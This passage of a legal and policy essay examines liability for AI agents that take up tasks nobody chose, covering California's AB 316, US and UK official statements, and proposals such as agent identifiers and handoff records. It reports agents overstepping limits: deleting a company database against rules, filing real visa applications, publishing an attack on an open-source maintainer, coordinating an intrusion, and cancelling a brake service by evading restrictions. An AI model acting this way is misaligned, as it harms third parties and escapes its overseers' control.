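The Directive does not help much with the other two acts, because it compensates only natural persons and only for certain kinds of damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used professionally. Januschewsky notes that the Directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough for a claim by themselves.

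The drivers whom the agent scored and moved to other shifts (act (a)) have mostly lost pay and perhaps suffered discrimination. For these losses, they would have to rely on employment, equality or data protection law. A driver could have a claim under the Directive if the new shifts caused a medically recognised illness, or if the agent scheduled such long hours that the driver fell asleep and crashed. In both cases, the driver would still have to prove that the agent was defective.

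The courier contract (act (b)) is further outside the Directive, because the retailer is a company and its loss is purely financial. The type of loss alone would rule out a sole trader's claim too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. The Directive does not prevent this, because it makes firms that sell agents under their own brand strictly liable for harm to people, not for lost money. PocketOS could not have claimed under the Directive for its deleted database either, because it held the data for business purposes.

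## Laws that bar the defence that the AI acted alone

A defendant in any of these claims might argue that the AI agent acted alone, so no person or company is to blame. California has barred that defence in civil lawsuits since 1 January 2026, and officials in the United States and the United Kingdom have rejected similar excuses. These measures make it harder for the people and companies behind an agent to avoid responsibility, but do much less to settle which of them should pay.

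### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added *section 1714.46* to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section defines AI much as the EU AI Act does, so it covers AI agents as well as much simpler systems.

As introduced in January 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applied only to those who "developed or used" AI and did not list any defences that would still be available. Legislators later added "modified", and amendments in September clarified which defences and evidence remain available. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release by the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm,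 so she may have been thinking more of chatbots than of agents that choose their own tasks.

A defendant can still make several arguments:

- The AI did not cause the harm. A van's brakes might have failed even if the garage had serviced them.
- Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm.
- Someone else was wholly or partly at fault, according to a summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.
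- The defendant took reasonable care. AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable, so a claimant in negligence must still prove carelessness.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower than it looks, because the same fact can support both a barred argument and a permitted one. Suppose an agent got around its restrictions by sending an email. The company using the agent can't argue "the agent did this, so we are not liable", but it can use the email as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. A judge would have to decide what the company was trying to prove.

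AB 316 probably matters most when a defendant treats its agent as an independent third person. In tort law, such a person's act can sometimes break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. AB 316 should stop a company from comparing its agent's unexpected decision to such an act, but the company can still dispute foreseeability, which often decides whether the link is broken.

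### Official statements in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it mainly as a cybersecurity measure. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. This includes "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully for a later criminal or unlawful purpose.

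Section 4 does not bar any defence. It targets people who use an agent to commit a crime, so it is of little help when an agent does something unlawful that nobody wanted. An executive order also can't remove the intent requirement from a criminal statute. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem at a Senate hearing. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, which is hard to prove if the agent chose the target.

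Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, went further at a conference on 25 September. He promised to resist treating AI agents as beings with wills of their own, and compared them to tools. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences". He also said that when companies claimed their agents had broken loose, audit trails often showed that the agents had followed instructions.

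Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that these remarks are not law, but they may indicate how the FTC will use its existing powers. Five days later, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the FTC had opened an industry-wide investigation into the dangers AI poses to consumers.

Ferguson's argument works best when the agent did what someone instructed it to do. It is harder to apply to an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department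 processed. If the instruction was "fill in this form", the model followed it, but nobody had told it to apply for a visa.

Brinsa makes a better version of the argument, based on access as well as instructions. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke its written rules, but it used a token that people had left accessible to it. On this view, people are responsible for an agent's power to act even if they did not choose the act. Several firms could still be responsible, since one may build the agent, another supply its credentials and a third write its instructions.

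Ferguson also argued, in a 2024 dissent, that the provider of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the tool unlawfully. If the FTC applied that reasoning to agents, a vendor might not be liable for a task that neither it nor its customer expected.

### UK regulators and a German court

UK regulators said in a joint statement on 30 October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The law firm Ashurst found the same principle in an earlier paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which several UK regulators coordinate their work.

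As the law firm Wiggin notes, the DRCF also acknowledged in that paper that greater autonomy, interactions between agents and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility". According to a summary by the accountancy body ICAEW, the DRCF suggested that model makers might build the basic tools for logging and emergency shutdown, system providers might adapt them to particular risks, and deployers might handle oversight and reporting. This advice is useful for preventing harm, and a court could consult it when deciding what reasonable care requires, but it doesn't determine who pays when harm occurs.

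A German ruling of June 2026 identified the responsible company more clearly, by treating Google's AI summaries as Google's own statements. As with Air Canada's chatbot, the company could not disown what its software had told the public. But Google had chosen to publish summaries, and the software was doing that job, so the ruling gives weaker support for holding a company responsible when its agent takes up an entirely different activity.

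The security expert Bruce Schneier would extend the principle. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes his view that a company should answer for an AI agent as it would for a human who wrote its summaries or signed its contracts. This clear rule would make the deploying person or organisation responsible, but a court would still need to identify the deployer, and a vendor whose product was badly designed might bear too little of the burden.

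### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has mostly preferred existing liability law to new AI rules. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to let the government become a liability shield for AI laboratories. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent telling Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

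Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the general case for this approach. A company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to test for it and build protections before release. Lawsuits are also one of the main ways injured people can get compensation while federal legislation moves slowly.

On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the President's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies of unspecified consequences if they did not report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that few precedents establish who must pay for harm caused by AI agents or how careful developers must be. One researcher told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users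 share responsibility for the instructions they give.

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues for changing the law. Stanciuc quotes Weil's warning that when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted, it may turn out that "no one could be liable under current law". This is a serious concern where the law requires intent, but it is less convincing when applied to all accidents, since negligence and product liability law can often make someone liable without proof that anyone intended the agent's act.

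At a private meeting in November, task force officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would be more willing to report them. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this account to an unnamed official and calls it a turnaround in the task force's approach.

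The proposal concerns action by government agencies, so it would not by itself stop an injured person from suing. But it does expose a problem with relying on liability, since the companies that fear lawsuits also hold much of the evidence claimants need.

### Someone must answer, but who?

The incidents behind the American debate made the responsible company unusually easy to identify. Anthropic and OpenAI had each developed the models involved and were testing them. The furniture retailer, by contrast, runs an agent that a vendor built on another company's model. The official positions point to different firms in that chain:

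| Source | Who must answer | The retailer | The vendor | The model maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Not decided; it bars a defence for those who "developed, modified, or used" the AI | Loses the defence | Loses the defence | Loses the defence |
| Executive Order 14409 | Anyone who "utilizes AI" for computer crime | Only if it meets the requirements of the crime | The same | The same |
| Ferguson | Whoever wielded the tool | Probably, since it set the goal | Perhaps, if it had reason to expect unlawful use | The same |
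| UK regulators | Organisations that deploy agents | Probably | Probably not, if it only supplies the agent | Probably not |
| Bessent | The creators | Probably not | Probably | Probably |

Courts need a test for who "used" an AI under AB 316, because the word could cover the retailer, the operations manager who typed the instruction, and even a customer who chatted with the agent. A court can reasonably interpret the word broadly, since it only determines who loses the defence that the AI acted alone, and using AI does not in itself make anyone liable under AB 316.

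It may also be unclear what an organisation has "deployed" under the UK statement. If the retailer's agent hires a second agent from another vendor, the retailer may not know that it has deployed anything new. A UK regulator could use the EU's test of authority to decide whether it has, but does not have to follow that test. Under the UK statement, an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibilities an organisation already has under other laws, but the statement does not create new ones.

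Other laws may identify a different person. *The Perp Walk* (Neely, 2026) describes a US appeals ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute about an agent that shopped for a customer. At a preliminary stage, the court regarded the customer, rather than the company behind the agent, as the one who had accessed Amazon's site. That conclusion concerned one computer-access claim, and the customer had wanted to shop. It may not apply to someone whose agent opens accounts on sites they have never heard of.

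There is a good case for barring this defence and letting courts decide who is liable. If defendants can't blame the agent, they have a strong reason to produce evidence against one another. A judge or jury can then consider who set the agent's goal, who gave it access and who could have prevented the harm. A rule that always held the deployer liable would sometimes put liability on the wrong firm, for example when a vendor had secretly weakened a safety setting.

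California courts already divide responsibility this way. Suppose a jury awards an injured pedestrian $600,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering, and finds the retailer 70% and the vendor 30% at fault. The pedestrian can generally collect the full $600,000 from either firm. For pain and suffering, the retailer owes only $280,000 and the vendor only $120,000.

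Courts can divide liability by percentage of fault only if someone was at fault. If the retailer, the vendor and the model maker each took reasonable care, a negligence claim can fail against all of them without any of them having to blame the agent. Uncertainty about who will be liable also weakens the incentive that Axios describes, because a vendor and its customer may each expect the other to pay for a safeguard. Leaving allocation to courts therefore seems adequate when someone was careless, but much less so when no one was.

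### The retailer in California

Suppose the retailer operates in California and its agent cancels the brake service (act (c)). The pedestrian sues the retailer, the vendor and the model maker. None of them can use the defence that the agent acted alone. Barring the defence makes little difference if the operations manager carelessly let the agent change safety records, because the retailer would probably lose anyway.

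In the version where everyone was careful, the retailer can still cite its precautions as evidence of reasonable care, so the negligence claim could fail despite AB 316. In a product liability claim, the vendor could not argue that the agent's email to the garage was an outsider's act.

The drivers' scores and lost shifts (act (a)) could also fall under AB 316, which applies to "a harm" without limiting it to physical injury. If the drivers sued for discrimination, the retailer couldn't argue in its defence that the agent acted alone. But the drivers would still have to prove intent if their claim required it. They would probably do better with a claim based on the scores' unequal effects, if they could show that the scores disadvantaged, say, older drivers.

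AB 316 matters least to the courier (act (b)). If the retailer refuses to pay, the courier's complaint is about a broken contract rather than a harm caused by AI, and contract law determines whether the retailer is bound. If the retailer instead sues the vendor over the cost of the unwanted contract, AB 316 could help the retailer, because the vendor "developed" the agent and could not claim that the agent acted alone. The vendor could still point out that the retailer gave the agent a broad goal and an email account, and rely on any limit on liability in its contract with the retailer.

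## Proposals for naming a responsible party

California's AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the AI agent, but it doesn't settle which defendant should pay. Use-based rules usually assign responsibility to whoever chose the use. If nobody chose it, a court needs some other fact it can check, and lawyers and policy researchers have suggested several. These facts don't all identify the same party, and the differences grow when a vendor hosts the agent, when a private person runs it, or when agents from several firms work in a chain.

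### Five tests that do not ask who chose the task

The simplest test is who started the agent. Someone nearly always did, and a court can establish this without asking what they intended. The test works well for private users. A hobbyist's agent may have no deployer under the EU AI Act because of the exception for personal activity, but someone still started it. The test works badly when agents pass work to other agents. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes one firm's agent handing work to a second firm's agent, which calls a third. No person chose that combination. If starting the first agent is enough, a customer booking a hotel room could be responsible for the software of three companies.

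Under a test based on access, the responsible party is whoever gave the agent the means to do harm. An agent can't reassign drivers until someone connects it to the shift schedules, and that decision usually leaves a record. The test suits hosted agents, because the vendor runs the software but the customer decides what to connect. It is less fair to private users. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than they expected. The agent was useless to them without a means of payment, so their providing one is little reason to make them bear the loss.

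Interface proposes that liability follow control, which depends on who can monitor the agent and stop it. It takes as its example the UK's law on automated vehicles, which shifts liability from the person in the vehicle to the manufacturer or software developer when the vehicle drives itself. Interface leaves liability largely with the user at the two lowest of its five levels of autonomy, begins to move it to developers and integrators at levels three and four, and puts more of it on developers and providers at level five. Moving liability to the vendor is sensible for a consumer's hosted agent, since the vendor can spot the same fault across thousands of accounts and switch a feature off. In a chain of agents, however, perhaps nobody can see the whole chain. Srinivasan notes that a deployer may not even know which further agents worked on its behalf.

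The comparison with cars is also weaker for businesses, because a company can usually decide how much its agent may do without approval, while a passenger can't change how a car drives. If liability falls as autonomy rises, the company could reduce its liability by turning approvals off. A court would therefore have to ask who could have kept control, not just who had it when the harm occurred.

Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* recommends holding developers responsible for technology they profit from, so that users don't bear the costs. A profit test is good at exposing hidden interests. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue. But the test fails for hobbyists. After the agent MJ Rathbun attacked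 a programmer online, the clearest attempt to profit was a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN, which appeared an hour or two after the story began to spread. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer suspects that opportunistic strangers created it.

Under the last test, the responsible party is whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a vendor with 1,000 customers could add an approval step for safety-related actions for £50,000, while each customer would have to spend £200 on checks to get the same protection. The vendor's solution costs only £50 per customer, so the vendor should be liable, which gives it a reason to act. This is the best of the five tests for preventing accidents, but probably the hardest to apply to a chain of firms. A court would need to know what went wrong between the firms and what each could have done about it. The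 injured person would need to know much of this before deciding whom to sue.

None of the tests works in every setting. Tests based on who started the agent or gave it access usually identify someone quickly, while tests based on who controlled it or could have prevented the harm most cheaply are better at reaching the firms that can make agents safer. A legislature could use a quick test to decide who pays the injured person and a slower one to decide who ultimately bears the cost.

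### Paying first and dividing the cost later

EU law already applies joint liability to firms responsible for the same defective product. Generally, the firm that pays the injured person then seeks contributions from the others. A legislature could extend joint liability to everyone in an AI agent's chain, even if nobody was careless and the product had no defect.

That would be a heavy burden for firms with a minor role, especially if the others are bankrupt or abroad. As Interface notes, strict liability usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, and answering customers' complaints is not abnormally dangerous. A legislature could meet part of this objection by limiting the rule to physical injury. Someone has to bear the risk of bankruptcy, and the firms, unlike the injured person, chose their business partners. This argument is weaker when the agents chose the partners.

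Srinivasan mentions joint liability and division by fault as options for chains of agents. A further option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless that developer shows otherwise. The developer may not have chosen the other agents, but it could have restricted which ones its agent could use.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares ordinary tort claims with immunity for firms that adopt safety measures and with no-fault compensation. It finds major obstacles to all three and calls for more research on combining them. Neither alternative to tort names a responsible party, since immunity shields firms from claims and no-fault schemes compensate people without identifying a defendant.

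Compulsory insurance would compensate injured people before the responsible firm is identified. Under the British scheme for automated vehicles, which Interface recommends as a model, an insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from the firm best placed to prevent the harm. AI agents would be harder to insure than cars because insurers have little claims history, and one faulty model update could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. Capped payouts or a shared pool for the largest losses could make the risk manageable, though caps would leave some victims without full compensation.

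Compulsory insurance also depends on catching people who don't buy it. The police can look up a car's number plate, but most AI agents have no similar identifier.

### An agent whose operator nobody could find

In February 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular open-source library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and because the task was meant for beginners.

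The legal case for holding the operator responsible looks fairly simple, because one person started the agent, gave it its accounts and could have stopped it. The operator said their supervision consisted of replies of five to ten words, and they usually answered news of a comment with "you respond, dont ask me". But nobody came forward for six days after the attack. Shambaugh publicly asked people running similar agents to check whether this one was theirs, and called it "untraceable" in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

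The operator then issued an anonymous statement, so Shambaugh still didn't know whom to hold responsible. The set-up made the operator hard to trace. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did. Activity records from GitHub, the code-sharing site, suggest that software was doing the work but don't show whose it was.

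In the United States, a claimant can sometimes sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order a website to disclose account details. This takes time and money, and the details may lead only to an email address that someone created for the agent. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. Shambaugh wants rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

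### Identifiers that lead back to a person

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with the system could look up information attached to the identifier, and investigators would know where to start after an incident. Chan and colleagues see the strongest case for identifiers where a system makes payments or contacts real people. The name of the underlying model would be much less useful, since thousands of people may be running the same model.

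Existing records only partly help to identify a responsible party. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) observes that access tokens and internet addresses can help attribute an incident, but that an address may not reliably identify an instance of an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports that current login and logging practices are based on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each online action. Agents can also split into versions, copy themselves or merge. The newsletter AI Frontiers therefore argues that a scheme should track an agent's ancestry and permissions over time.

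Proposals differ on what an identifier should prove. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) calls for evidence, verifiable by a third party, that the user explicitly authorised critical actions. Such evidence would settle many arguments about payments, but it would not help much with a task the agent chose for itself, because there may be no authorisation. An injured person needs to know who runs the agent, whether or not the operator approved what it did.

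The weakness is that people who want to cause harm won't register their agents, and anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model at home. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to know whether such schemes will work at scale, partly because people may tamper with them or get around them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

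Platforms could do much of the enforcement by refusing agents that have no identifier. GitHub, for instance, could require one from every agent account and reveal the operator's name only under a court order. Some determined wrongdoers would still evade the scheme by having their agents pose as people, but it could work reasonably well for self-chosen tasks because many of the agents involved will belong to ordinary businesses with no reason to hide.

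### Records of what agents tell each other

When several agents contribute to an accident, identifying one operator isn't enough. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Without these records, a claimant may be unable to show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing fault.

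For example, a furniture retailer's agent might ask a courier's agent for faster deliveries, and the courier's agent might get a third firm's route planner to remove the drivers' rest breaks. If a tired driver crashes, the records would show whether the retailer's agent asked for shorter breaks or only for faster deliveries.

Some of the tools for naming a responsible party exist. Srinivasan points to published conventions for tracing agents' actions and to work on agent identity by NIST, the US standards agency. Srinivasan thinks a law that makes firms use these tools is missing. *AI Identity* (2026) gives a less optimistic account of the tools, finding that no technical standard covers a delegation from beginning to end.

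Handoff records could be very large. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Even though OpenAI ran all of these agents, it reported their involvement only five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The records would also contain personal data and business secrets. A legislature could limit access to them and require firms to delete them after a fixed period, although harm sometimes takes years to appear.

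Srinivasan's scheme also has a gap, because it links each agent to its developer but not to its operator. Willison (2026) noted that MJ Rathbun seemed to run on OpenClaw, an agent program. Knowing who made OpenClaw did not identify the person running that copy. A handoff record should therefore name the operator too.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill, would require registration and records for many consumer agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026 as its only sponsor, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It appears to have still been there in early December.

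The bill is largely about competition. It would require large online platforms to let users delegate tasks such as shopping and managing accounts to outside agents. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) sees independent agents as a possible counterweight to the platforms' power.

The June discussion draft, published as the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Anyone who operates or offers an agent for use on them would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, including a private person who runs an agent only for themselves. Under the draft, an agent must:

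- keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and avoid foreseeable harm to the user;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- get the user's express permission before passing its authority to another firm's agent, which then owes the same duties.

CyberScoop reports that the draft bill would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. This would help with tracing, but only where the bill applies. GitHub may not have enough American users to count as a large platform, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a person's browser and act as that person.

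The bill does less to decide who is responsible. It imposes the duties of care and loyalty on the agent, which is software. Providers must take reasonable measures to ensure that their agents comply. For enforcement, the draft attributes "a pattern or practice of violations" to providers, so a single harmful act might not be enough to hold them responsible. Most of the duties protect the user rather than outsiders. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

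### Duties on developers whatever the use

Some proposals impose duties that apply before anyone gives the agent a goal, so they hold whatever tasks the agent later chooses. Research ICT Africa recommends that developers disclose their datasets and build in ways to trace and interrupt agents. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

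Developers can't test an agent in every workplace where it might be used. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when agents operate in real settings. For example, a model could pass every test before release and still cancel a van's brake service once deployed.

Defenders can answer that a good safety duty doesn't depend on predicting the task. A reliable way to stop an agent is useful whether the agent is scoring drivers or emailing a garage. These duties would complement liability rules because a breach could help a claimant prove carelessness or a defect, but they would not by themselves determine who pays.

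### Legal duties for the AI itself

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose "Law-Following AIs" for high-stakes settings. In The Regulatory Review's summary, developers would design these agents to refuse illegal actions, even ones that would serve their principals' goals. The law would place duties directly on the agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. An agent would identify the laws that apply, keep up with changes and seek help in difficult cases.

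Imposing a legal duty on an AI agent would not compensate anyone, because software has no money. It could still help close the gap in vicarious liability. If a statute treated an agent's conduct as a breach of legal duty, courts would have a wrong to attribute to the deployer, although the statute would probably have to require them to do so.

Agents would also face legal questions that lawyers can't answer with confidence. For example, whether scoring drivers is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act can depend on the vendor's brochures. A cautious agent would check with a manager before it started. This check may be the most useful part of the proposal, because a manager who said yes would have chosen the use.

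### Making the agent a legal person

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and a human would own. It could hold property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits in its own name. Because it would also own the computing power its AIs need to achieve their goals, Arbel and colleagues expect it to respond to the threat of liability.

Owners could use A-corps to protect themselves from liability. If an A-corp held £500 and an injured person had a claim for £1 million, limited liability would protect the owner, and the victim would recover at most £500. A legislature could require minimum assets or insurance, but then most of the victim's protection would come from the insurance.

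*Binding Agent ID* rejects making agents themselves liable. It considers tying agents to responsible people or organisations the only workable approach, partly because AI has no legal status. Its disagreement with the A-corp proposal is limited, since an A-corp would also link every agent to a human owner. For an injured person, this disagreement matters less than whether they can recover money from the owner.

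### The retailer's three surprises

The five tests mostly point to the furniture retailer or its vendor, but they do not always agree. For the brake service, the table assumes the hardest version, in which everyone was careful and the agent got around its limits by emailing the garage:

| Test | (a) Drivers' scores | (b) Courier contract | (c) Cancelled brake service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the agent | The retailer | The retailer | The retailer |
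| Who granted access | The retailer, which connected the shift schedules | The retailer, which provided email | Unclear, because the retailer provided email but restricted access to bookings |
| Who could monitor and stop it | The retailer, and the vendor as host | The retailer, and the vendor as host | Perhaps nobody in time, as the accident happened the next morning |
| Who profits | The retailer and the vendor | The retailer and the vendor | The retailer and the vendor |
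| Who could prevent the harm most cheaply | The retailer, by not letting the agent change shifts | The retailer, by blocking contracts, or the courier, by phoning a manager | Probably the vendor, by requiring approval for messages that affect safety |

Compulsory insurance would help the pedestrian most. The retailer's insurer would pay for the injury and then argue with the vendor over the missing approval step. An identifier would do little for the pedestrian, because the van already has a number plate. It would be more useful to the courier, which could check that the agent offering a year's work belonged to the retailer.

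The drivers would gain nothing from a policy that covers only physical injury. They would benefit more from a record of the agent's actions, if they had a right to see it. The record could show when the scoring began, which shifts it affected, and how long the scores were used before a manager noticed.
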